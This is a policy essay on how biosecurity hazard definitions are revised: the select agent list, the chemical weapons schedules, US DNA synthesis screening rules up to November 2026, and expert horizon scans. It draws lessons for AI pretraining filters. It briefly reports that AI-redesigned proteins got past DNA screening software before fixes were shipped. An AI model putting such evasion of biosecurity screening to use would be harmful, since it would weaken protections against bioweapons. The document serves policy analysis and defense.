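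None of this was new in 2024. To show that *Brucella* was unlikely to attract interest as a weapon, HHS cited a 2006 review by Pappas and colleagues, which had already called its place among such agents "mainly of historical significance". Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens* describes an earlier USDA proposal, from January 2016, to remove two of the three *Brucella* species and the crop disease. The January 2017 rule kept them on the list, so their removal came nine years after the first formal proposal.

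Public opposition does not explain the delay. Of the 335 comments HHS received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one *Brucella* species and two wanted to keep them listed. In 2024, HHS received 37 comments in favour of removal and none against.

The listing was expensive for researchers who studied the disease. HHS estimates that registering takes a laboratory 12 hours of staff time a week for eight months, or about $29,000. Shipping a listed agent between states cost a few thousand dollars because few couriers would take it, whereas a permit to move the delisted agents costs $150. Of the 236 registered institutions, 112 were registered for *Brucella*. Only three of those held no other select agent, so most will stay registered, and HHS expects them to save little directly.

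The restrictions did more harm by preventing research. USDA reported that they had effectively prohibited vaccine trials in which animals catch the disease naturally, and had limited studies of large animals. Laboratories also shared fewer samples, and commenters told HHS that fewer scientists were entering the field. These reports come from people who wanted the rules lifted, and neither agency measured the loss. But the reports consistently describe the rules hindering research, and a security rule ought not to obstruct work such as developing a brucellosis vaccine for wildlife.

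USDA cited the fungus that causes Valley fever as a precedent. Since the agencies delisted it in October 2012, researchers have done more work on it and doctors have become more familiar with the disease. USDA did not compare this with what would have happened had the fungus stayed listed, so the evidence that delisting helped is only suggestive.

A few people objected to the removals. One argued that the horse virus kills a high proportion of infected animals, that insects able to carry it live in the United States, and that getting a matching vaccine from abroad could take months. USDA agreed that the disease is deadly but replied that the law concerns the likelihood and effects of a deliberate attack. Another objector wanted to keep *Brucella* on the list until a better vaccine existed, and described an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary workers were exposed while vaccinating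 cattle. USDA answered that antibiotics are widely available in the United States and deaths are rare.

The horse virus objection seems the stronger of the two, because it is about whether the countermeasure would arrive in time. A vaccine stored abroad reduces a hazard less than one stored locally. USDA relied on its emergency plans, which may well be enough for a disease that horses do not pass directly to each other.

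The delisting was easier to accept because other protections remained. The recommended laboratory precautions for *Brucella* did not change, vets must still report outbreaks, and the government's programme to eradicate the disease in livestock continues. A developer could treat a fading hazard the same way, by dropping the subject from the pretraining filter for its next model but keeping it in the deployed classifier for a while in case the decision turned out to be wrong.

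A removal also has to reach everyone who copied the list. UCF's *Pathogen list* (2025), a form that the Florida university issued for researchers to fill in in March 2025, still includes the three *Brucella* species, which the government had delisted two months earlier. The university took its list from federal guidance of May 2024 on risky research, and may have had to follow that guidance as written.

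### Names, tiers and thresholds

In the 2024 revision, HHS also changed several names. It widened one definition by replacing "Ebola virus" with *Ebolavirus*, the name of the whole genus, so any virus that scientists later place in that genus becomes a select agent without a new rule. A filter that excludes whole families of viruses has the same advantage.

HHS also added a footnote that links to a website with the current scientific names of listed viruses. Staff can update the website when biologists rename a virus, without waiting years for the next revision. A developer could manage a keyword list the same way, adding new synonyms at any time and reserving formal review for new hazards.

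A more precise definition is not always better. Monkeypox virus has two main variants, and HHS regulates only the more dangerous one. HHS proposed listing that variant by name instead of the whole virus, but dropped the idea because common diagnostic tests can't tell the variants apart. A laboratory that finds the virus must therefore treat it as regulated until it knows which variant it has. Similarly, adding a distinction to a filter's criteria is pointless if the classifier can't detect it in a document.

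Tier 1 covers the most dangerous agents and requires extra security. HHS agreed that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin do not meet the Tier 1 standard, but kept them there because the toxin does and different rules for the two would have confused laboratories. For another toxin, HHS doubled the amount that a laboratory may hold without registering, after new modelling showed that the old limit was out of line with those for comparably lethal toxins.

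Maintaining the list in two sets of regulations also led to a mistake. HHS proposed moving Nipah virus to Tier 1, but USDA forgot to propose the same change in its own rules and corrected the omission in the final version. A developer who keeps separate criteria, keywords and labels should expect similar mistakes and check for them at each revision.

### The chemical schedules

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, determine what member states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history or high risk of use as weapons and few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large amounts. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

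Any member state can propose a change to the chemical weapons schedules by sending it to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, it is approved. Otherwise the decision goes to the Conference, where every member state has a seat. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, so even an unopposed change takes about a year.

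For 22 years, states added nothing through this procedure. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1 that October, and Russia later made its own proposal. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The four new entries, some of which cover whole families of chemicals, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and 20 months after the first proposal.

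Scientists had known about the gap. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of 25 experts, follows developments in science and technology. Ahead of the treaty's 2013 review conference, it noted that a former Soviet scientist had described these agents, but said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Its caution was understandable, since it had little besides one man's account. Governments may also have hesitated because listing a chemical in the schedules publicly reveals its identity. Still, the warning was on record more than five years before the Salisbury poisoning, and the list was changed only after the poisoning.

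Since 2025, the board has had a temporary working group on artificial intelligence, which is examining the risks of AI and its possible uses in enforcing the treaty. The group can advise the Director-General, but only the member states can add entries to the schedules. New entries would lag behind AI-designed chemicals, because software can propose molecules much faster than governments can agree on entries. Entries that cover families of chemicals would help, but only with molecules that resemble known weapons.

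### A definition that needs no updating

The Salisbury attack was illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention even though the nerve agent was not on any schedule at the time. The treaty defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, covers chemicals nobody has invented yet, so it can't go out of date the way a list does.

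The general purpose criterion depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, and chlorine shows why. Water companies use it to make drinking water safe, and it is on none of the three schedules, but OPCW investigators have found that Syrian government forces dropped it on people as a weapon. A ban based only on a list would either burden every water company by including chlorine or permit such attacks by leaving it out.

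A pretraining filter has only a document to examine, so it can't determine a future reader's purpose or the quantity of chemical involved. The writer's purpose may be clear, but the same paper on chlorine could help an engineer or an attacker. The filter would have to replace "intended for harm" with something like "useful for harm", which describes a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Safeguards around a running model can get closer to the original idea because they can use evidence about the person as well as the chemical, much as an inspector would. A classifier that reads a whole conversation sometimes has evidence of what the user wants, although users can lie. Vetted access does better because the model's provider can check whether a customer works at a water company or a university.

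Developers can borrow part of the general purpose criterion by basing their rules on effects, for example by excluding text that would substantially help someone make a weapon. Such a rule would rarely need rewording, but labels made under it would still go out of date, like those behind the Deep Ignorance filter. States and inspectors can apply the criterion to a new chemical because they learn about it before deciding.

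US research policy has recently moved from listing named agents toward assessing possible consequences. In 2024, one commenter told HHS that a list could no longer deal with unknown or engineered agents and asked for a system based on risk. HHS replied that the 2002 law requires a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review. It also acknowledged that new technology is making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically. In July 2026, the government announced a separate policy for high-risk biological research. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must judge a project's possible consequences before the government funds it, instead of checking it against a limited list of pathogens. This is feasible for grant applications, which people read one by one, but a pretraining filter has to process hundreds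 of millions of documents.

### What a data filter could copy

The select agent list would make a poor filter for text because it names organisms, and most papers about a listed organism deal with diagnosis, treatment or animal health. Before 2025, a filter that removed every paper on *Brucella* would mostly have removed veterinary papers. The list works better for filtering biological sequence data, though it has the drawbacks of any narrow exclusion.

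The procedures around the list are more useful than the list itself. HHS and USDA have to justify each entry against published criteria, so a reviewer can see which facts the entry depends on. If an agent is listed partly because no treatment exists, the approval of a treatment is a clear reason to review the entry. A label that only marks a document as hazardous doesn't include the facts a reviewer would need to recheck. Recording a short reason with each group of labels would take little effort and make it much easier to find labels that a new vaccine or technique had made outdated.

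The interim rule is also worth copying. A company could add an urgent hazard to its deployed classifier on the day its experts agree, invite objections for 60 days and then decide whether to include the hazard in the next training filter. It could use the same quick process for removals, since it doesn't have to follow the government's rules on public comment. The *Brucella* case suggests it should, because the ordinary procedure didn't require anyone to finish a removal that almost everybody supported.

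Developers should probably ask for outside comments as well. The list was obstructing brucellosis research, and many researchers in the field told the government so. Scientists who use a filtered model could do the same if, before training the next model, its developer published a list of the topics the filter removes, without the documents or the detailed criteria.

The deadline should change because the agencies can meet their two-year review requirement by starting a review, and nothing happens to the list if they are late. A developer could instead refuse to start a pretraining run unless it had finished a review within, say, the previous six months. Each model's definition would then be at most six months old when training began, however long the review had taken.

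## DNA synthesis screening: from listed organisms to dangerous functions

Most biologists who need a piece of DNA order it online from a supplier that makes and ships it. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and other responsible suppliers first compare each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

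A sequence of concern is a DNA sequence that should prompt investigation when a customer orders it. Its definition combines a rule about what is dangerous, a database to compare orders with, and a minimum length, because very short stretches of DNA match harmless organisms by chance. The supplier applies the definition to each order, so a correction can take effect with the next one. Corrections to a filter on an AI model's pretraining data can't take effect that quickly. Even so, the US government took 13 years to first revise its definition.

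*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the definition from its beginnings to 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the latest version, which gives the main role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The lengths below are in nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA.

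| Version | What suppliers screen for | Minimum length | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Closest match to a listed agent, in double-stranded DNA | 200 | Voluntary | October 2010 |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Listed agents, plus sequences from any organism that contribute to disease or toxicity, in DNA or RNA | 50 | Voluntary | October 2023 |
| White House framework, 2024, first stage | Listed agents only | 200 | Condition of federal research funding | Planned for 26 April 2025 |
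| White House framework, 2024, second stage | Also harmful sequences from unlisted organisms | 50 | Condition of federal research funding | Planned for 13 October 2026 |
| Executive order, 2025 | No new definition, but 90 days to revise or replace the framework | None set | Binding on federal agencies | 5 May 2025 |
| National policy, 2026 | Sequences on a list, or picked out by an algorithm, that NIST will maintain | 50 | Condition of federal life sciences funding, with outside verification and penalties | In stages until October 2027 |

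### Why suppliers began with listed organisms

In its 2010 guidance, HHS told suppliers to look for the select agents and, on foreign orders, for organisms and toxins on the Commerce Control List, which covers exports that may need a licence. Under the "best match" test, the supplier searched a public database for the known sequence closest to each stretch of the order. If that sequence came from a listed agent, and no unlisted organism matched equally well, the supplier was supposed to follow up with the customer.

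Screening for listed agents made sense at the time. The law already restricted those agents, so companies did not have to decide for themselves which organisms were dangerous. It would also have been odd to restrict the DNA of a microbe that anyone could legally buy whole. Biologists had no good alternative either. In August 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. HHS turned down requests for a broader definition and for a government database because it could not write objective criteria for either.

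HHS also rejected a proposal to flag every organism above a set degree of similarity to the order. Experts would have had to review far more results, and nobody could justify a particular cutoff. A 2004 law illustrates the difficulty of setting one. Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. That arguably covers vaccinia, the related virus that doctors use as the smallpox vaccine. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law and suggested that experts explore a definition based on what a sequence does. Suppliers were not due to start using such a definition until almost 20 years later.

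In 2009, two large DNA suppliers wanted to check orders automatically against a list of dangerous sequences that they would keep up to date. Other companies preferred to compare each order with the whole public database and have an expert examine the closest match. The list was faster and cheaper, but critics thought it less thorough, and its supporters soon withdrew the proposal.

The winning method relies partly on a public database that stays current without any review, because scientists constantly add sequences to it. These include sequences from harmless relatives of dangerous microbes, which help suppliers recognise genes that both share. But someone still has to decide which organisms belong on the list.

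### Thirteen years between versions

HHS said in 2010 that it would review the guidance "on a regular basis", without setting an interval. Epstein and colleagues found no concerted government effort to do so until 2018. That January, Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus whose genome many experts had thought too difficult to build. Government and industry then began to consider stronger screening. HHS held several meetings, but the review lapsed.

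HHS began revising its DNA synthesis screening guidance in August 2020, when it asked for public comments. It published a draft in April 2022 and the final text in October 2023, 13 years after the previous version. If discoveries were spread evenly over those 13 years, the guidance would take an average of six and a half years to reflect each one.

The volume of comments was manageable. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* counts 15 distinct responses totaling 220 pages in the first round, and 26 totaling 79 pages in the second. The pandemic probably contributed to the delay, since the HHS office in charge was also responsible for emergency preparedness.

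The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, built a shared database of regulated pathogens without waiting for the government. Its 2017 protocol calls for updating the database every year. That would cut the average wait for a new hazard to be added to six months, but the updates take in sequences that authoritative bodies have already identified as hazardous. If a government takes nine years to change its list, the old entry will remain in the database through eight or nine yearly updates.

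Britain's voluntary guidance of October 2024 deals with part of this problem by referring to current and future versions of the official British list. When the list changes, the definition changes too, without anyone having to reissue the guidance.

### Adding what a sequence does

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) kept the listed agents and added sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they come from. The 2022 draft called for published experiments showing that such a sequence directly harms a host. For untested sequences, it still let suppliers rely on similarity to a sequence with a verified function.

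Several commenters found the definition ambiguous. Many wanted a central database of sequences of concern, although some warned that publishing it could help people who intend harm. HHS conceded in the final text that a full database might not exist yet and encouraged companies to keep developing one. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, the department deliberately included some practices that suppliers could not adopt immediately, so that the guidance would stay relevant for longer. This approach is reasonable for voluntary guidance but would work poorly in a binding rule, because a company cannot tell whether it has complied with a definition when nobody has compiled the examples.

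In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tied screening to federal money. Under its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), funding agencies would require researchers to buy from suppliers that follow the framework, and suppliers would vouch for their own compliance. The framework postponed the more difficult screening. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would at first screen only for listed agents, and would have until 13 October 2026 to prepare to screen for shorter sequences and for dangerous functions in unlisted organisms.

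OSTP gave three criteria for choosing the additional sequences: the scientific evidence that a sequence contributes to harm in people or animals, how likely someone is to recognise that it could be misused, and how easily they could misuse it. The second and third can change without any new finding about the sequence itself, for example if a paper draws attention to it or a new technique makes it easier to use. Reviewers therefore have to reconsider old decisions as well as look for new hazards.

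In September 2024 OSTP revised the framework and narrowed the definition in one respect. The April version covered any sequence found only in a listed agent, while the revision covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Most genes in a dangerous bacterium do routine work, such as building the cell wall or copying DNA, and a scientist may want one for reasons unrelated to the disease. Defining hazards by function can therefore both reduce false alarms about listed organisms and catch more hazards outside the list, which moving a similarity cutoff cannot do.

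### AI-designed sequences and the update of 2025

A protein's function depends largely on the shape it folds into, and proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Many such proteins have evolved naturally, and biological design tools can now propose new ones, so a harmful protein's sequence need not closely resemble any in a supplier's database. Gammack says this makes comparison with known threats less reliable. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time, and recommends sorting orders into risk levels by function.

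In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study of this problem in *Science*. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, some AI-redesigned proteins could get past suppliers' screening software. The researchers ran these tests on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous.

The team borrowed its procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public. It worked privately with organisations that build and use screening tools so that they could test for the problem and improve their software. Screening companies had shipped their fixes by the time the paper came out, though each DNA supplier still had to install them.

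The researchers also had to decide how to share their data, because the details other scientists need to check and build on the result could also show someone what the old software missed. The team passed the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that also offers free screening software. Anyone who wants access must explain who they are and what they intend to do, and reviewers decide how much they may see. The arrangement allows for releasing material later if it stops being hazardous, a possibility for which most hazard definitions make no provision.

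DNA suppliers need to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a complete database of those sequences could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, encrypts both the order and the database and compares them without decrypting either. The supplier can screen orders without being able to read the database, and the customer's designs stay confidential.

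The 2025 update was quick partly because nobody had to agree on a new hazard. The companies only had to get better at recognising functions already known to be harmful. If biologists discovered a new way for a protein to cause harm, someone would first have to decide that it belonged in the definition, and a software company could not easily make that decision alone.

A year later, staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, wrote that many current protocols may need further patches because AI agents have become more capable (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). They added that new laboratory techniques mean that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They strongly support screening but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would fund other work.

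### A deadline without guidance

OSTP had allowed suppliers about two and a half years to prepare for the wider definition, and expected the science to change in that time. Much of the preparation was up to the government, because the 2023 executive order behind the framework had told NIST to develop technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways of testing suppliers. Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had produced these when the new administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

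In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In response, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together researchers, companies and government, stressed in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) that screening standards need regular updates. OSTP missed the deadline and had still not issued a new framework a year later.

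The old timetable was still officially in place. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) warned in Law360, a legal news service, that the standard would change from resemblance to function in eleven days. Suppliers would then have to identify sequences of concern by what they do, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance before the deadline on how to apply the standard, but had not issued it.

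It was doubtful whether the deadline still bound anyone. Epstein and colleagues think the 2025 order cancelled the funding requirement. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) say in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the framework's standing had been in question since the government withdrew the order behind it. Ram wrote as if the change would go ahead. A conscientious supplier could not be sure that the new definition was in force, and would have had trouble applying it anyway.

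Announcing a broader definition well in advance is a good idea, since companies need time to build tools and better scientific evidence may emerge. But the extra time helps only if someone does the work, and the government cancelled the instructions to do it about nine months after setting the date.

### What the November policy settled

The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 23 days after the old deadline and 15 months after the deadline in the 2025 order. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

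The policy partly closes the gap that Ram described, which was that suppliers had no official body to tell them which functions count as dangerous. NIST will now maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying others. It will also write the screening standards and test whether suppliers meet them. Companies had been asking for an official list since at least 2020, when they told HHS that the lack of one led to inconsistent screening.

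But NIST still has to do this work, and the requirements take effect over 340 days. It is unclear what suppliers should do about unlisted organisms until then, or how far NIST will go beyond the old lists. NTI describes sequences of concern as stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, which could mean screening for listed organisms or for dangerous functions. An algorithm at least lets NIST include unlisted sequences.

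The White House plans to review the policy at least every four years. That is a long interval for a field whose screening software needed a significant repair in 2025 and may already need others. If the definition could change only when the policy did, the average discovery would wait 24 months for a review, and another phase-in like the present one would add about 11 months. NIST can avoid most of that delay by updating the list and algorithm between reviews, so its update schedule matters more than the White House's review schedule.

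NIST's schedule will depend on its budget, because the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, worries that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. If funding ran short, NIST could probably keep the existing list online but stop looking for new entries. Outsiders might not notice for some time, because they couldn't tell from an unchanged list whether anyone was still checking for new hazards.

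All three specialists broadly welcomed the policy. Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some key wording vague and thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap. He also expects a heavy workload for the biosafety officers who must apply the policy at universities.

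NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the outside testing and the penalties. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for themselves. An institution can now lose its funding immediately for a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years. Mehta and Hopkins, writing before the policy came out, warned that without validated ways to measure what screening software can detect, suppliers may comply only formally, with little gain in security.

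The most common criticism is that the policy applies only to federally funded research. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may well do so, but NTI points out that a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

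Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy applies only in the United States. However, foreign suppliers that want federally funded customers will have to comply, and American buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world market, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Gronvall also objected that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, which does limit what any definition of dangerous sequences can achieve, however often NIST revises it. She would like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

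### What Congress might add

A later president could withdraw the policy, as happened to the order behind the 2024 framework, but a law would be harder to undo. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year after the bill became law to issue regulations and would then have to maintain them.

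The regulations would contain the details, so the department could revise the definition without asking Congress to amend the law. The bill would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says this is meant to make policy flexible enough to keep up with the field. Tests of new design tools against current screening software could then prompt a revision before anyone misused the tools, much as the Microsoft-led study did.

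NTI wants Congress to go further and combine the best parts of S. 3741 and a House bill. Its proposals include a review of the rules every two years and tests with AI-designed sequences. A fixed interval would help, but revisions to the select agent list have run late despite having one. Congress would do better to set a deadline for the department to publish a decision and to fund NIST to prepare it. Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of a Congress, so sponsors would probably have to start again in January 2027.

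### Installing a new definition

If NIST adds a newly discovered hazard to its list, the makers of screening software can send the change to every supplier that uses their product, and the suppliers can apply it to the next day's orders without retraining anything. The main risk of delay is verification, because if NIST had to retest each program after every change to the list, suppliers might wait months for an update that took a day to write. It would be sensible to approve the software once and allow updates to the list without retesting.

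Suppliers can also correct some past mistakes by screening old orders against the new definition. With eight years of records, they could find out who bought a sequence that now looks dangerous, though they cannot recall DNA they have delivered. By contrast, the publisher of an open-weight model seldom knows who has kept a copy.

An overly broad definition also does less damage here than in a pretraining filter, because the mistakes get noticed. When a supplier wrongly flags an order, someone contacts the customer, who can explain what the DNA is for. The customer loses some time, and the supplier learns that the rule is too broad. This makes it reasonable to add a doubtful sequence first and gather evidence afterwards, as HHS did with its interim rule on hybrid coronaviruses. But experts have to examine the flagged orders, which limits how broad the definition can be. Suppliers told HHS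 in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs as DNA became cheaper.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are harder to keep current. Under the November policy, a new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Each job on a connected machine can therefore be checked against the latest hazard definition. But Gronvall notes that the policy leaves out the many machines already in use. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, so an older machine with no screening can stay in use for as long as its owner keeps it.

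## Expert forecasts of new hazards: AI-designed viruses and mirror bacteria

NIST could add a new hazard to its DNA screening list and have suppliers checking orders for it within days, but someone has to recognise the hazard first. The publisher of an open-weight model needs to know about it even earlier, before training the model. Both depend on experts to forecast what biology will soon make possible. Experts have made such forecasts in organised group exercises, a national report and a public warning, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

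### How a horizon scan works

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan by 27 experts from Britain and the United States. Their procedure resembles the Delphi technique, in which people score questions privately, hear each other's reasons and then score again. Private scoring makes it harder for one senior or talkative person to set the group's view.

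Each expert submitted two to five issues that might affect society within about 20 years. The organisers asked for issues narrower than "dual-use research" but broader than a single meeting about one type of experiment. Merging duplicates left 70 issues. Everyone then scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for its mix of plausibility, novelty and likely impact, and noted whether they had heard of it before.

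Some people give high marks to everything, so the organisers converted each score x to a z-score,

z = (x − m) ÷ s,

where m is that expert's average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the expert's scores vary. If one expert averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100, a score of 700 becomes 2. For an expert who averages 650 with a standard deviation of 50, the same 700 becomes only 1. The organisers ranked the issues by their average z-score.

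The group took 34 issues forward and assigned each to two or three people, most of whom did not specialise in it, who checked the evidence. At a workshop in Cambridge, the group discussed every issue, scored them all again in private and settled on a final 20.

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with a larger and more international group:

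| | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27 | 38 |
| Issues submitted, after merging | 70 | 83 |
| Shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Publication | November 2017 | May 2020 |

The second round of scoring changed the rankings substantially. In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues credit the discussion, but only 25 of the 38 experts attended, so part of the change may come from who attended.

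They also secretly appointed four devil's advocates, two to propose more speculative issues and two to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the shortlist and four (44%) reached the final list, compared with 24% of all the issues submitted. A developer could easily copy this method to get unlikely but serious hazards discussed.

The experts in the first scan agreed only a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their first-round scores was 0.15, and the median correlation between two experts' rankings was about 0.11. This was well above chance, and Wintle and colleagues call it substantial, but a different 27 people could easily have chosen a different 20 issues. The 2020 list was very different, even though half of the 2020 participants had taken part in the first scan. Kemp and colleagues attribute the difference to the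 new participants, better methods, a wider definition of the field and changes in the research itself.

This type of scan also deliberately omits some issues. Wintle and colleagues dropped some because the field already discussed them widely, including extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent, and others because they seemed too improbable or too far off. That makes sense for a paper meant to tell readers something new, but a hazard definition also has to cover familiar dangers. A developer running its own scan should therefore score issues on likelihood and severity, not novelty.

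In 2020, an average of about 70% of the participants had already heard of each issue that passed the novelty test. A scan mostly collects what some specialists already know and passes it on to people who don't, which is still useful to an AI company with few biologists.

### How accurate the scans have been

Kemp and colleagues informally reviewed the 2017 list and reported developments on four of its 20 issues. A researcher had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes, military funding of bioengineering had remained large, and more efficient photosynthesis had raised plant growth by about 20% in a field study. Many COVID-19 vaccine candidates also came from platforms first developed for other diseases. They did not score the other 16 issues, and suggested that future scans could come with systematic reviews of accuracy.

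The 2017 scan's choice of subjects was better than its timing. It put vaccine platforms among the issues that would matter most after more than ten years, but they became important in three. It put the weakness of lists based on species names in the same group. Wintle and colleagues explained that a microbe's functions make it dangerous, whatever its name, and recommended adding descriptions of dangerous traits to the lists. HHS made a similar change to its DNA screening guidance six years later. The scan also put biofuels from artificial photosynthesis among the issues that would matter within five years, but they remain a minor source of fuel. A developer should probably take a scan's subjects more seriously than its dates.

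Other fields offer some evidence for the method. Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-running Delphi exercise in health was accurate on 14 of 18 issues. They also cite conservation scans that identified microplastics about six years before the public noticed them. But a score such as 14 out of 18 covers only the issues the panel named, so it leaves out hazards that nobody submitted, which would be the worst kind of error for a filter.

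*Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* reports the criticism that horizon scans in medicine lack objectivity when they are based on expert opinion, and adds that people cannot keep up with the volume of new research. Its alternative is to analyse which papers cite each other. This could show a panel that a subject is growing quickly, but someone would still have to judge whether it is dangerous.

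Organisers could make their accuracy easier to check by giving each issue a date and a probability. "Automated design tools will become important" is almost impossible to prove wrong, but a group's accuracy can be checked if it makes many forecasts like "There is a 30% chance that a design tool will do a certain task by 2030". Wintle and colleagues recommended repeating their scan every two years or so, and Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat theirs every three. Either interval is a long time to leave a filter unchanged, but a company could ask a smaller group to update the list between scans. The OPCW's standing board of scientific advisers already works this way for chemical weapons.

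### A finding about viruses, and a result six months later

In March 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a committee report on whether AI-enabled biological tools could help someone create an agent capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic. The committee found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no biological dataset that anyone could use to train such a tool.

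The committee was confident because a virus depends on many parts working together and on its interactions with a host, and the available data on how a virus's genes affect its behaviour was scarce and noisy. The committee also thought that evolution might stay unpredictable even with the best AI tools and the fastest computers.

That September, a team from Arc Institute and Stanford University posted a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, reporting that they had made working bacteriophages with genomes written by an AI model. *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to The New York Times, the researchers made 285 of the proposed genomes, and 16 produced working phages. Some of these multiplied faster than the natural phage the team had used as a template.

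This appears to refute the finding. A bacteriophage is a virus, and the report's summary says "a virus" without limiting it to viruses that infect people. Chapter 3 is just as broad, saying that current tools cannot design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. The finding's claim about data also looks doubtful. The National Academies thought viral sequences alone were unlikely to be enough, because a model would also need data linking sequences to traits. But for this one group of phages, a model trained on sequences produced working genomes.

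There are also good arguments that the result falls outside what the committee meant. Its task concerned agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and the formal conclusion of chapter 3 includes that limit. A phage that infects a laboratory bacterium is weak evidence that a model could design an agent that spreads between people, because the model would have to predict much more about the host.

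The report uses "de novo" to mean design without an existing example, as distinct from design based on a single reference. King, Driscoll and colleagues say in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that they used the phage ΦX174 as their template. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times that the resulting viruses are not radically new and tend to be very similar to natural ones.

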